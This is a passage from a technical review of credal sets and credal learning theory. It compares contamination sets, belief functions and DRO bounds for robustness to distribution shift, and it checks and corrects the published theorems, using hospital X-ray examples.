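A single contamination set with fraction *c* has diameter *c*, whatever its reference distribution *P*. Two members (1 − c)P + cQ and (1 − c)P + cQ′ differ only in their second terms, so the distance between them is *c* times the distance between *Q* and Q′. The distance between *Q* and Q′ is at most 1, reached when they put all their weight on different outcomes. If every fitted distribution has the same fraction *c* and their hull has diameter *d*, the contaminated hull has diameter (1 − c)d + c.

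With the unequal fractions of the example, the probability of ω₂ ranges from 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82. The diameter is therefore 0.74, only 0.04 more than without contamination, but the set is much larger in other directions. In the triangle of all distributions over three outcomes, the hull of the fitted distributions covers 9% of the area, and the contaminated hull covers 35%.

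A contamination set protects poorly against a small error in a fitted mean. Suppose the fitted distribution is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true mean is 0.1. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.04, so a total variation ball with that radius includes the true distribution. No contamination set with *c* below 1 includes it, because every member must give each event at least 1 − *c* times its fitted probability, and the true distribution gives events far enough out in the left tail less than that.

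### What bounds on events leave out

Caprio and colleagues state that the contaminated hull is the same as the set of all distributions *P* that satisfy

P(A) ≥ min over i of (1 − ε_i) L_i(A)

for every event *A* other than the certain one. The right-hand side is the hull's lower probability, and the set of all distributions that respect a lower probability is its core. For one contamination set the two are indeed equal. For several they can differ, and they do in the paper's own example. The distribution (0.58, 0.08, 0.34) satisfies every bound. But only the second contamination set contains a distribution that gives ω₁ a probability as high as 0.58, and that distribution is (0.58, 0.14, 0.28). A mixture can reach 0.58 only by putting all its weight there, so (0.58, 0.08, 0.34) is not in the hull. The core's area is about a third larger.

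The reason is easier to see without contamination. In all four fitted distributions, and therefore in every mixture of them, ω₁ is at most as probable as ω₃. The bounds on events do not preserve this relation, because they allow ω₁ a probability of up to 0.4 and ω₃ a probability as low as 0.1. The core therefore contains (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and covers 29% of the triangle, compared with 9% for the hull of the four distributions. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (2008) describes the core as a projection of the credal set on events. Bounds on expectations, which determine a credal set uniquely, would exclude (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The quantity that is 1 for ω₁, 0 for ω₂ and −1 for ω₃ has an expectation of 0.3 under this distribution, but at most 0 under every member of the hull.

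The core always contains the original set, so a membership assumption that is true for the original set is also true for the core. The two sets have the same diameter because their upper and lower probabilities of events are the same. The drawback of using the core is a higher worst-case risk. If a model has losses of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three outcomes, its worst-case risk is 0.5 over the hull of the fitted distributions and 0.65 over the core.

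### Densities bounded by a plausibility function

Another construction uses belief functions, which describe evidence that may point to a group of outcomes without singling one out. A mass function *m* gives non-negative weights that add up to 1 to sets of outcomes instead of single outcomes. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, defines the belief and plausibility of an event *A* as

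Bel(A) = total mass of the sets that lie inside A,

Pl(A) = total mass of the sets that overlap A.

Belief is a lower probability, and plausibility is the matching upper probability. Contamination sets are a simple case, in which each outcome ω has mass (1 − c)P(ω) and the set of all outcomes has mass c.

Caprio and colleagues use only the plausibilities of single outcomes, which they derive from the fitted distributions in three steps:

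1. For each outcome, they take the highest fitted probability. In the example this gives (0.4, 0.8, 0.6).
2. They divide these values by the largest of them, which gives (0.5, 1, 0.75).
3. The credal set contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most this probability.

The set contains all four fitted distributions, since dividing by 0.8 only raises the limits. It also contains (0, 1, 0), which makes ω₂ certain, and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which makes it impossible, so the diameter is 1, the maximum. Any bound that adds the diameter to an error rate is then useless. Caprio and colleagues write that the limits are not too stringent, so the set quite plausibly contains the next distribution. The set does cover 69% of the triangle, but this is because it allows ω₂ any probability from 0 to 1. Dividing by the largest value always gives one outcome a limit of 1, and the diameter is then 1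 whenever the other limits add up to at least 1.

The usual belief function with these plausibilities puts its mass on nested sets, with 0.25 on ω₂ alone, 0.25 on ω₂ and ω₃ together, and 0.5 on all three outcomes. The event "ω₁ or ω₃" then has plausibility 0.75, so ω₂ must have probability at least 0.25. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) proves that, for finitely many labels, the core of an upper probability built from nested sets in this way is never empty. In the example, the core has diameter 0.75 but excludes the first two fitted distributions, which give ω₂ probabilities of only 0.1 and 0.2.

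| Credal set | Share of all distributions | Diameter | Contains all four fitted distributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of the fitted distributions | 9% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Core of that hull | 29% | 0.70 | Yes |
| Hull with contamination | 35% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Core of the contaminated hull | 46% | 0.74 | Yes |
| Limits on single outcomes | 69% | 1.00 | Yes |
| Nested belief function | 50% | 0.75 | No |

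For continuous data, the construction with limits on single outcomes has a more serious problem, because it compares a probability density, which depends on the unit of measurement, with a plausibility, which does not. Suppose the fitted distribution of patients' heights is normal with a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, and its curve is rescaled to a peak of 1. If the heights are in centimetres, the area under the curve is 17.5, and many densities fit below it. If they are in metres, the area is 0.175. A density must have an area of 1, so none fits below the curve and the credal set is empty.

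### Lower probabilities and natural extension

Caprio and colleagues call their last construction subjectivist, because it starts from lower probabilities that the developer states directly. The training data can suggest them. In their example the possible labels are the numbers 1 to 10. The first data set consists of three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second of six 5s and two 6s. Each observed label gets as its lower probability the lowest frequency it has in any data set, but data sets in which it does not occur do not count. This gives 1/3 for the label 4, 1/3 for 5 and 1/4 for 6. The lower probability of a larger event is the higher of two values:

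- the sum of the lower probabilities of its labels;
- 1 minus the sum of the highest frequencies of the other observed labels.

For the event "4 or 6" these values are 7/12 and 1/4, so its lower probability is 7/12 and the probability of 5 can be at most 5/12. In the second data set 5 has a frequency of 3/4, so the credal set excludes that data set's empirical distribution, even though the data set was used to build it. The lower probability of 1/3 for the label 4 also excludes this distribution, because 4 never occurs in the second data set. Together the bounds leave only the distributions between (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/3, 5/12, 1/4). The credal set has a diameter of 1/12, while the two data sets are 5/12 apart.

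Caprio and colleagues ignore zero frequencies because data sets without common cases would otherwise give observed cases a lower probability of 0. But their rule fails for such data sets. If two hospitals have no X-ray in common, each image's lower probability is its frequency at its own hospital. These values add up to 1 for each hospital, and so to 2 in total, which no distribution can satisfy. The lower probability is therefore not consistent, which *Uncertainty measures* (2021) defines as being respected by at least one distribution. Ordinary minima, with zeros included, avoid both problems. In the numerical example, they give a set that contains both data sets and has a diameter of 5/12.

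The bounds so far cover only events made up of observed labels. Walley's natural extension gives lower probabilities for all other events without adding assumptions. It assigns each event the lowest probability it has under any distribution that satisfies the original bounds. The event "5, 6 or 7", for example, gets 2/3, the same as "5 or 6". The core of the extended lower probability is the credal set.

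In the example, the event "4, 5 or 6" has a lower probability of 1, so the extension gives the label 7 an upper probability of 0. Any label absent from every training set is treated as impossible in the same way. For X-rays, this would exclude every hospital with new patients. The developer can leave room for new cases by multiplying all the lower bounds by, say, 0.9, which allows unseen labels a total probability of up to 0.1.

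### Whether the next domain lies in the set

All of these constructions assume that the next domain's distribution belongs to the set. Caprio and colleagues consider this assumption natural when the data sets come from similar experiments, and point out that it is weaker than the usual assumption that one fitted distribution is exactly right. They suggest adding expert opinion in healthcare, and updating the set as new data arrive. They leave to future work a proof that the set contains the right distribution with high probability.

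Such a proof would need an assumption about how domains arise. Suppose that hospitals are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Ignoring ties, the prevalence at the next hospital then lies between the lowest and highest of the first *N* with probability (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). This probability is 1/2 with three hospitals and reaches 95% with 39. These figures apply to a single number per hospital, but a distribution over *K* outcomes has *K* − 1 free dimensions, and a hull of *N* distributions has at most *N* − 1. If *K* exceeds *N* and hospitals can vary in every direction, the next distribution lies in the hull with probability 0. Contamination thickens the set, but the *N* data sets do not show how much thickening is needed.

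Even this argument requires exchangeability or some similar assumption. Without one, the *N* data sets are compatible both with a next hospital that resembles the others and with one that has a new scanner or treats a new disease. Only a set that contains every distribution would cover all these possibilities, and it would give no useful bound. The developer also usually has a reason to doubt exchangeability, such as knowing that the first hospitals were large teaching hospitals and the next is a rural clinic.

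Adding domains makes it easier for a new distribution to fall within the credal set, but can also make the set less informative. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024) call it a paradox that a convex hull never shrinks when evidence from another source is added. One unusual domain can greatly enlarge it. They recommend checking for outlying domains and considering whether to include a domain with very few cases. Removing an outlier makes the set smaller, but the smaller set may not cover the next domain if it is just as unusual.

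### Tests with data from the new domain

Once some data from the new domain are available, a developer can test the assumption. The specification test of Chau and colleagues has as its null hypothesis that the new distribution is a mixture of the known ones:

1. The program divides each data set into one part for estimation and another for testing.
2. On the first part, it finds the mixture of known domains that is closest to the new domain. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest difference between the averages of any function in a chosen class of smooth functions.
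3. From the second part, it draws one sample from the new domain and another from the estimated mixture.
4. It compares their MMD with the values it gets after randomly exchanging cases between the two samples. If the original value is unusually high, the test rejects membership.

The estimated mixture weights are never exactly right, and in a precise enough comparison this error would look like a real difference. The sample used for estimation therefore has to grow faster than the sample used for testing. The recommended version uses, for example, 10,000 cases per data set for estimation and 1,000 for testing. In simulations with mixtures of three ten-dimensional normal distributions, the test with a fixed split rejected true membership more often than the intended 5%, even with larger samples. The recommended version rejected it only slightly too often in small samples, and its rejection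 rate approached 5% in larger ones.

The guarantee on false alarms holds only in the limit of large samples. With enough data, the test also detects any fixed departure from the hull. The test can give good evidence against membership in the hull, but a failure to reject is weak evidence for it. "Verify" is therefore too strong a word when Chau and colleagues present the test as a way to verify assumptions with a small amount of deployment data. If 1% of a new hospital's patients have a disease that no other hospital has seen, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, and no test could then detect the difference. A test of the joint distribution also needs labelled cases. With unlabelled X-rays, a developer can test only whether the inputs look like a mixture.

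A different approach, conformal prediction, sets the size of the credal set from a model's errors on earlier cases. In *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024) train a model on inputs that each come with a distribution over the labels, such as the shares of annotators who chose each one. The model learns to predict these distributions, and they measure its errors on separate calibration cases. For a new input, the credal set contains every distribution within a threshold distance of the prediction. The threshold is roughly the 1 − α quantile of the calibration errors, so that the set includes the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

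This result requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which may not hold under distribution shift. It also concerns the label distribution for one input, while Caprio and colleagues need the joint distribution of inputs and labels in a domain. A developer could apply the same idea with domains in place of cases. For 95% coverage, this requires at least 19 calibration domains beyond those used for training, and good estimates of the calibration domains' distributions. Even then, the 95% would be an average over calibration sets and new domains, not a probability for one particular hospital.

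Other tests examine sets of classifiers, which give several predictions for the same input. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (2022) tests whether some mixture of a finite set of classifiers is calibrated, meaning, for example, that events with a predicted probability of 30% happen 30% of the time. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) criticises this test for using the same mixture for every input, and allows it to vary. Neither test shows that a set of data distributions contains the next domain's distribution. A classifier can be calibrated without giving the true probabilities for each patient, and a test on data from known hospitals does not establish calibration at a new one.

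### Comparison with the assumption behind a DRO radius

DRO's radius rests on the same kind of assumption, since the training sample justifies only the part of the radius that covers sampling error. Likewise, more cases from each known hospital improve the distributions used to build a credal set, but we still have to assume that the set contains the next hospital's distribution.

Several domains give the developer more information than one because they show which directions of change have occurred. A hull uses this information, whereas a ball around one distribution allows every direction equally. In the example with three outcomes, a total variation ball around the first fitted distribution needs a radius of 0.7 to contain the third. That ball also contains (0.9, 0.1, 0), although none of the four training sets suggests that ω₁ could be so common.

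The hull's disadvantage is that it has no margin. The distribution (0.31, 0.09, 0.60) is 0.01 away from the first fitted distribution, but it lies outside the hull because ω₂ has a probability of at least 0.1 in all four training sets. A ball with a radius of 0.01 around the first distribution contains it. A developer can combine the hull and the ball by allowing all distributions within a small distance of the hull. The set then covers small changes in every direction and large changes only in directions seen in the known domains, but the developer again has to choose a radius.

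## What credal learning theory guarantees

Once a developer has a credal set, the theorems of Caprio and colleagues bound the risk of a model trained by ERM. Each of their three main theorems assumes that the training cases come from an unknown distribution *P* in the credal set, and bounds the model's risk under that same *P*. In the hospital example, the developer builds the set from earlier hospitals' data, then trains a model on *n* labelled X-rays from a new hospital and uses it at that same hospital. Caprio and colleagues call these *n* cases a test set, although the model learns from them. Only corollaries cover a shift between training and use, and they add the diameter of the credal set to the bounds.

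All the results use the simple loss, so risk means error rate. The worked examples, counterexamples and repairs below are independent checks, not results from the paper.

### The first theorem

The first theorem assumes that the class of models is finite and contains a perfect model, one with zero risk under *P*. For an error level *t*, call a model bad if its risk exceeds *t* under at least one extreme point of the credal set, and let M(t) be the number of bad models. With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk of the ERM model under *P* is then at most

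t = ( log M(t) + log(1/δ) ) / n.

The proof has five steps:

1. The perfect model makes no errors on the training cases, so the ERM model makes none either.
2. A model with risk above *t* under *P* gets a random case right with probability below 1 − t. It gets all *n* independent cases right with probability below (1 − t)^n, which is at most e^(−tn).
3. Every such model is bad, because its highest risk over the credal set occurs at an extreme point, as in group DRO, and must also exceed *t*. At most M(t) models therefore have risk above *t* under *P*.
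4. The probability that at least one of these models gets every training case right is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, and so at most M(t)e^(−tn). This step is called the union bound.
5. The ERM model can have risk above *t* only if this happens. Setting M(t)e^(−tn) equal to δ and solving for *t* gives the bound.

The proof of the classical theorem is the same, except that it omits step 3. The theorem uses the number of models in the class instead of M(t), requires no credal set, and holds for every distribution *P*.

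The credal bound defines *t* only implicitly, because M depends on *t*. M(t) changes in jumps, so the equation for *t* may have no exact solution. But M(t)e^(−tn) falls as *t* rises, so the developer can use the smallest *t* for which this product is at most δ.

### When the credal set lowers the bound

With 1,000 models, 500 training cases and 95% confidence, the classical bound is (log 1,000 + log 20)/500 = 0.0198. If only 100 of the models are bad, the credal bound is (log 100 + log 20)/500 = 0.0152. The gain is modest because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of bad models. Halving the classical bound would take either a credal set that leaves only seven bad models or a doubling of the training data to 1,000 cases. For a fixed class, both bounds fall in proportion to 1/*n*, although Caprio and colleagues write that theirs has a faster rate. The credal bound's advantage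 shrinks as *n* grows, because a lower *t* makes more models bad.

The lower figure holds only if the other 900 models have an error rate of at most 1.52% under every distribution in the credal set. A developer who can identify these models can use one of them and have that error bound across the whole set, with no training at the new hospital and no 5% chance of failure. In general, if M(t) is smaller than the class, some model has a worst-case risk of at most *t*, and minimising the worst-case risk, as in DRO, will find one. The theorem therefore improves on the classical bound only when the developer could get a stronger guarantee from the same credal set.

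For contamination sets, the improvement often disappears. For any model, a set with contamination fraction *c* has an extreme point that puts weight *c* on a case the model labels incorrectly. The model's risk under that extreme point is at least *c*, so if *c* exceeds *t*, every model is bad under some extreme point. With *c* = 0.1, all 1,000 models are bad and the bound returns to 0.0198. The contaminated hull in the last section has the same problem, because its largest contamination fraction is 0.3.

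### Training in one domain and using the model in another

Suppose the developer trains the model on cases from *P* and uses it under another member *Q* of the credal set. The model's risks under *P* and *Q* differ by at most the diameter of the set, so with probability at least 1 − δ,

risk under Q ≤ t + diameter.

A single contamination set with *c* = 0.1 has a diameter of 0.1, so the bound in the example is 0.0198 + 0.1, or about 0.12. The bound could not be much lower, because every model has a worst-case risk of at least 0.1 over the set. A hull with a diameter of 0.7 gives a bound of 0.72, which is worse than guessing between two labels. For whole X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, whose distributions are about 0.999 apart, the bound exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. More training data lowers *t* but not the diameter.

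Cuzzolin (2024), in *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty*, tried to bound the worst-case risk over the credal set directly. The first version of the bound assumes that some model is perfect under at least one distribution in the set. But the training cases may come from another distribution in the set, under which that model makes mistakes, so step 1 of the proof fails. Cuzzolin therefore proposes the stronger assumption that every distribution in the set has a perfect model of its own.

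This restores step 1 but not step 2. A model can be perfect under the training distribution and wrong about most cases under another member of the credal set. Such a model gets every training case right with probability 1, however many there are. Cuzzolin presents the theorem as a sketch and leaves a full treatment to future work.

Caprio and colleagues also consider a sample whose distribution changes partway through, with *k* cases from one member of the credal set and *n* − *k* from another. They train a separate model on each part and bound the sum of the two risks, which amounts to applying the first theorem twice. The developer must know when the change happened, and the result does not cover a single model used throughout.

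The stated confidence also appears too high. Each of the two bounds fails with probability at most δ, so the proof shows only that both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, not 1 − δ. Replacing log(1/δ) with log(2/δ) in each bound corrects this. With 250 cases in each part and the classical count of 1,000 models, the sum of the bounds rises from 0.079 to 0.085. In the version for infinite classes, one term also contains *n* where the derivation gives *k*, which makes the bound too small.

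### Classes without a perfect model

Real labels contain errors, so a perfect model rarely exists. The second theorem drops this assumption and compares the ERM model with the best model in a finite class:

risk ≤ lowest risk in the class + √( 2(log M′ + log(2/δ)) / n ).

The classical version uses the size of the class in place of M′. With the same 1,000 models and 500 cases, the added term is 0.206, about ten times the bound for a class that contains a perfect model. Halving the added term takes four times as much data.

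Caprio and colleagues replace the size of the class with M′, the number of models whose training error differs from their risk under some extreme point by more than half the bound. This number depends on the training sample, but a union bound is valid only for a list of models fixed in advance. Suppose a thousand people each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. If one person wins, a union bound over the list of winners would put the chance that anyone wins at 0.1%, when the chance before the draw was 63%. The proof therefore does not establish the smaller bound, although the classical one still holds.

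The count M(t) from the first theorem gives a valid replacement. A model whose risk is more than *t* above the lowest risk in the class has a risk above *t*, so it is one of the M(t) bad models, and this list does not depend on the sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages stray from their expected values, such a model matches or beats the best model on the training cases with probability at most e^(−nt²/2). The union bound then gives

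t = √( 2(log M(t) + log(1/δ)) / n ).

With 100 bad models this is 0.174, where "bad" now means a risk above 0.174. The other 900 models again have a better guarantee, because their risk is at most 0.174 everywhere in the set, without adding the lowest risk in the class.

Caprio and colleagues also add the diameter under distribution shift. They compare the model's risk under *Q* with the lowest risk under *P*. Comparing it with the risk of the best model for *Q* requires adding the diameter twice, because that model's risk may also differ between *P* and *Q*.

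### Infinite classes

Most classes of models in machine learning, such as neural networks with adjustable weights, are infinite, so counting does not work. The usual substitute is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models' errors can match random signs. It is defined as

R_n(P) = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i ℓ(h(x_i), y_i) ],

where the *n* cases come from *P* and each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The third theorem bounds the excess of the ERM model's risk over the lowest in the class by

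4 × (highest complexity at any extreme point) + √( 2 log(2/δ) / n ).

Caprio and colleagues consider only the extreme points because expectation is linear in the distribution. But Rademacher complexity is an expectation over *n* independent draws from *P*, which is not linear in *P*, and it can be higher for a mixture of extreme points than for any one of them.

The theorem fails as a result. Suppose every label is 0, the credal set contains every distribution of inputs between 0 and 1, and the class contains all classifiers. Each extreme point puts all its weight on one input, so a sample from it is a single case repeated *n* times, whose errors can hardly match random signs. With 100 cases and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.43. But if the inputs are spread evenly over the interval, ERM may choose a classifier that predicts 0 on the 100 training inputs and 1 everywhere else. This classifier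 has no training errors, yet its risk is 1.

The theorem holds if we take the highest complexity over the whole set instead of its extreme points, but the bound is then harder to compute. A simpler correction works for a set with *K* extreme points. If the complexity at each extreme point is at most C/√m for every sample size *m*, then splitting a mixed sample of size *n* by the extreme point each example came from shows that the complexity of any mixture is at most √K times C/√n. For the hull of three hospitals' distributions, this increases the first term of the bound by a factor of about 1.7.

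Caprio and colleagues presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2024. The problems described here are in the fourth version of the manuscript.

### Experiments with simulated data

In the first experiment, Caprio and colleagues computed the first theorem's bounds for 100 simple classifiers at 95% confidence. The credal set was the hull of three normal distributions with means −5, 0 and 5, and the sample came from the one with mean 0.

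| Training cases | Bad models | Credal bound | Classical bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 | 0.7450 | 0.7601 |
| 100 | 96 | 0.0756 | 0.0760 |
| 500 | 98 | 0.0152 | 0.0152 |

The credal bound is 2% lower than the classical bound with ten cases and 0.3% lower with 500. Changing the means to −0.1, 0 and 0.1 gave 80 bad models with ten cases and a credal bound 2.9% lower than the classical one.

These counts are hard to explain. With ten cases, a bad model is one with an error rate above about 0.74 under some extreme point. The three distributions in the second hull are almost identical, so 80 of the 100 classifiers would have to be much worse than guessing. Perhaps the experiment used a lower threshold, since the paper elsewhere describes bad models loosely as those with a risk above 0. That would make the count too high and the credal bound higher than necessary.

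A second experiment drew training and test cases from the same normal distribution 1,000 times. The ERM model made no errors on the test cases, so its error rate was below the classical bound. This result supports the classical theorem, but the experiment involved no shift.

The third experiment flipped 10% of the labels, so that no perfect model existed. Caprio and colleagues trained a classifier on three samples combined and tested it on a fourth. Its error rate exceeded that of the best possible classifier by 0.20 when *n* was 10 and by 0.004 when *n* was 500. They conclude that the results validate the second theorem, but the bounds in their table do not come from its formula. The values for the credal bound, such as 0.076 for 100 cases, are those of the classical bound for a class with a perfect model. The values for the classical bound match its formula only with base-10 logarithms,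 which give 0.268 for 100 cases instead of 0.407.

Caprio and colleagues list tests on real data, other loss functions and a comparison with robust learning as future work.

### Environments and annotators

A developer cannot tell from a single diameter whether the distributions in the set differ in their inputs or in their labels. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Structured Credal Learning*. They start with input distributions, called environments, and annotators, each of whom assigns a probability to each label for any given input. Pairing each environment with each annotator gives the joint distributions, and the credal set is their convex hull. For example, three hospitals and four radiologists give 12 joint distributions.

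Two distributions with the same annotator are as far apart as their input distributions. If they have the same environment, their distance is the average total variation distance between the two annotators' label probabilities. For the whole set, let

- *a* be the largest distance between two input distributions;
- *b* be the largest average distance between two annotators in any one environment;
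- *g* be the largest distance between two annotators at any single input.

Venkatesh and colleagues prove that

max(a, b) ≤ diameter ≤ a + min( b, (1 − a)g ).

The factor 1 − *a* appears because the annotators can add to the distance only where the two input distributions overlap. Elsewhere, the distributions can already be distinguished from the inputs alone.

For example, suppose 10% of the X-rays at one hospital and 40% at another are unclear. Two radiologists agree on all clear images, but one labels every unclear image positive and the other labels it negative. Then *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.4 and *g* = 1, so the diameter lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The actual diameter is 0.4, the distance between the two radiologists' labels at the second hospital. Using the upper limit of 0.7 instead of the diameter in a risk bound separates the contributions of images and labels, but loosens the bound.

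The radiologists disagree on 10% of images at the first hospital and 40% at the second. A developer who measured disagreement only at the first would underestimate it at the second. Venkatesh and colleagues call this a gating effect, because the environment determines how much of the annotators' disagreement is visible. In one of their simulations, the two input distributions stayed about 0.38 apart as both shifted through the input space, but the distance between the joint distributions rose sharply where the annotators disagreed.

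### Estimating the diameter from disagreement

With only one environment, *a* is 0 and the diameter equals *b*. If each annotator always gives the same label to the same image, *b* is the highest share of images on which any two of them disagree. The developer can estimate this share without knowing the correct labels. With *K* annotators and *n* images, the error of the estimate is at most

√( log(K(K − 1)/δ) / (2n) )

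with probability at least 1 − δ. For ten annotators and 95% confidence, 375 images are enough to estimate the diameter to within 0.1. If the annotators report probabilities instead of single labels, the developer can average the distances between those probabilities, and the same guarantee applies.

Disagreement overstates the diameter when an annotator may label the same image differently on different days. If two radiologists each make random errors on 10% of images, they have the same label probabilities, so the distance between them is 0, yet they disagree on 18% of the images. Venkatesh and colleagues note that disagreement is only an upper limit on the diameter in such cases, but their formula for noisy annotators equates the two. For error rates *u* and *v*, it gives the rate of disagreement, *u* + *v* − 2*uv*, but the distance is |*u* − *v*|.

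All the experiments use simulated data. The first combined 20 normal input distributions with 10 annotators, which gives 40,000 ordered pairs of joint distributions, and every distance lay within the proven limits. When both the environment and the annotator differed, the upper limit exceeded the distance by an average of 0.165 for annotators with label probabilities and 0.096 for those with fixed labels. Another test estimated the diameter for five annotators with fixed labels from 1,000 inputs at a time. The average error was 0.012, for diameters that averaged 0.465.

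With noisy annotators, the estimates exceeded the proven upper limit on the disagreement rate in 52 to 99% of the runs, depending on the noise. This does not contradict the theorem, since the limit applies to the true rate. When many pairs of annotators have similar rates, the highest estimate tends to be too high. With error rates of up to 50%, the average estimate was 0.521, compared with a true maximum of 0.500. The test compares estimated and true disagreement rates, so it is no evidence that either equals the diameter.

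*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) also fixes the input distribution but allows a set of label distributions for each input. It shows that the resulting joint distributions form a credal set, and keeps the full range of a model's risks over this set instead of only the highest.

### A lower bound of half the diameter

A better algorithm cannot always avoid the error that disagreement causes. Venkatesh and colleagues consider two annotators who agree except on a share *b* of the inputs. One annotator labels the training data, but the other's labels may count as correct when the model is used. Any prediction on a disputed input contradicts at least one annotator, so the model's error rates against the two add up to at least *b*, and the higher is at least *b*/2. The diameter of this credal set is *b*, so no amount of training data can guarantee a risk below half the diameter.

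If two radiologists disagree on 20% of X-rays, a model that reproduces the first one's labels perfectly has a 20% error rate against the second's. That error rate equals the full diameter, as in the upper bound for ERM. A model that sides with each radiologist on half of the disputed images has a 10% error rate against both, which is the lowest possible worst-case error. Venkatesh and colleagues write that no bound can improve on linear dependence on the diameter in the worst case. They are right about the linear form, but the constant can still improve by a factor of two, as it does here when the model splits the disputed images between the radiologists.

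The result also concerns particular sets, not every set with a given diameter. For example, if two hospitals have completely different images, the set of their two distributions has a diameter of 1. But if one rule gives the correct label at both hospitals, a model that follows it has zero risk at both.

Venkatesh and colleagues suggest training against the worst pair of environment and annotator, which is group DRO with each pair as a group. This can cover combinations missing from the original data, such as one hospital's radiologists reading another hospital's X-rays, if the developer has those radiologists' labels for the new images or a reliable model of them. The method needs no radius, so they call it free of hyperparameters, but the developer still has to choose the environments and annotators. Their smoother training objective also has a setting that controls how strongly the worst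 pair dominates. Their experiments test distances and estimates but not this training method.

### Comparison with domain-adaptation bounds

The theory of domain adaptation has addressed the move from one domain to another for longer. Its best-known bound, which Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010, is

risk in the new domain ≤ risk in the training domain + s + λ.

Here *s* is the largest difference between the two domains, over all pairs of models in the class, in how often the pair gives different predictions for the same input. λ is the lowest sum of the two risks that a single model in the class can achieve. Both risks are true risks, so a bound from finite data also needs terms for sampling error.

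This measure of distance ignores differences between the domains that do not affect the models' predictions. Suppose two hospitals always place different metal markers on their X-rays, so the total variation distance between their image distributions is 1. A finding appears in 30% of the images at one hospital and 35% at the other. At each hospital, a rule that predicts pneumonia exactly when the finding is present is wrong for 2% of images with the finding and 2% of those without. If the class consists of this rule, its opposite and the two constant predictions, *s* is 0.05 and λ is 0.04. For the first rule, the bound is 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.11. A bound that adds a diameter of 1 is useless because an error rate can never exceed 1.

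The credal corollary could use a similar measure, because its proof requires only a limit on how much the risk of any model in the class can change between two members of the set. In this example the largest change is 0.048, for the constant predictions, and adding it instead of the diameter makes the bound much tighter.

The two approaches also require different information. A developer can estimate *s* from unlabelled X-rays at the new hospital, but λ also depends on the labels there. The credal bound needs no data from the new hospital, but assumes that the hospital's distribution belongs to the set. Both approaches have trouble when labels change between domains. If two hospitals have the same distribution of images but their radiologists would disagree on 20% of X-rays, then *s* is 0, but λ is at least 0.2 because no model can agree with both groups on the disputed images.

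## The size and shape of the set: conservatism against tightness

The diameter of a set of distributions limits how much any model's risk can change within the set. DRO instead computes the worst-case risk of one model at a time, so for the same set it can give a tighter upper bound on that model's risk than an argument from the diameter.

### One set, two guarantees

Domains A and B, from the comparison of worst-case risk and upper expectation, show the difference. A model has losses of 0, 1 and 4 on three kinds of case. In A, these cases have probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, so the model's risk is 0.35. In B, they have probabilities 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, so its risk is 0.85. The total variation distance between the domains is 0.2.

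If the model may meet any mixture of A and B, its worst-case risk is 0.85. The diameter argument starts from the risk in A and assumes that all the probability that changes place moves from the lowest loss to the highest:

0.35 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.15.

The factor of 4 is the largest loss. It does not appear in the bounds of Caprio and colleagues because they use error rates, where the largest loss is 1. Both 0.85 and 1.15 are valid bounds, but 1.15 is loose because only half of the 0.2 moves to cases with a loss of 4, and the rest moves to cases with a loss of 1.

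The two approaches also affect training differently. The diameter is the same for every model, so adding it does not change their ranking, and minimising the credal bound amounts to ERM. DRO may select a different model. For example, a cautious model might have a loss of 0.5 on every case. ERM with data from A selects the original model (0.35 against 0.5), while DRO selects the cautious one (0.5 against 0.85). If the model is then used only in A, the loss is 0.15 higher with DRO's choice, which is conservatism in the sense of performance given up. Using a credal bound does not give up performance in this way, because enlarging the set only raises the bound and leaves the selected model unchanged.

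The looser bound is useful when the developer cannot compute the tighter one. Computing the figure of 0.85 requires the model's losses on cases from B. A hospital that buys a finished model may have only a test result from A and an estimate of the diameter, which are enough to compute the looser bound. The same diameter also works for every model in the class, and the credal bound includes an allowance for sampling error. In the setting of Venkatesh and colleagues, the developer can estimate the diameter from disagreement between annotators, without knowing the correct labels. If the diameter is 0.02, a model with a true error rate of 5% in one domain has an error rate of at most 7% in any other, without retraining. At a diameter of 0.5, the bound is too loose to be much use, and the developer needs data on the losses.

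### Six sets that contain the same new domain

A developer with data only from A who wants to cover B must choose the set's shape and then its size. The table gives the smallest set of each shape built around A that contains B, and the worst-case risks of two models. The first model has losses 0, 1 and 4, and the second has a loss of 1 on the first kind of case and 0 on the rest, so the second model's risk is 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. The figures follow from the definitions and formulas in earlier sections.

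| Set | Size needed | Worst-case risk, losses 0, 1, 4 | Worst-case risk, losses 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of A and B | none | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Chi-squared | r = 0.317 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| KL | r = 0.120 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| CVaR | α = 1/3 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Total variation | r = 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Contamination | c = 0.25 | 1.26 | 0.85 |

For the first model, the chi-squared set gives almost the same value as the mixtures, because the change from A to B is close to the worst change of its size. The total variation set gives 1.15, the same value as the diameter argument gives, because it contains the distribution obtained by moving 0.2 of the probability from a loss of 0 to a loss of 4.

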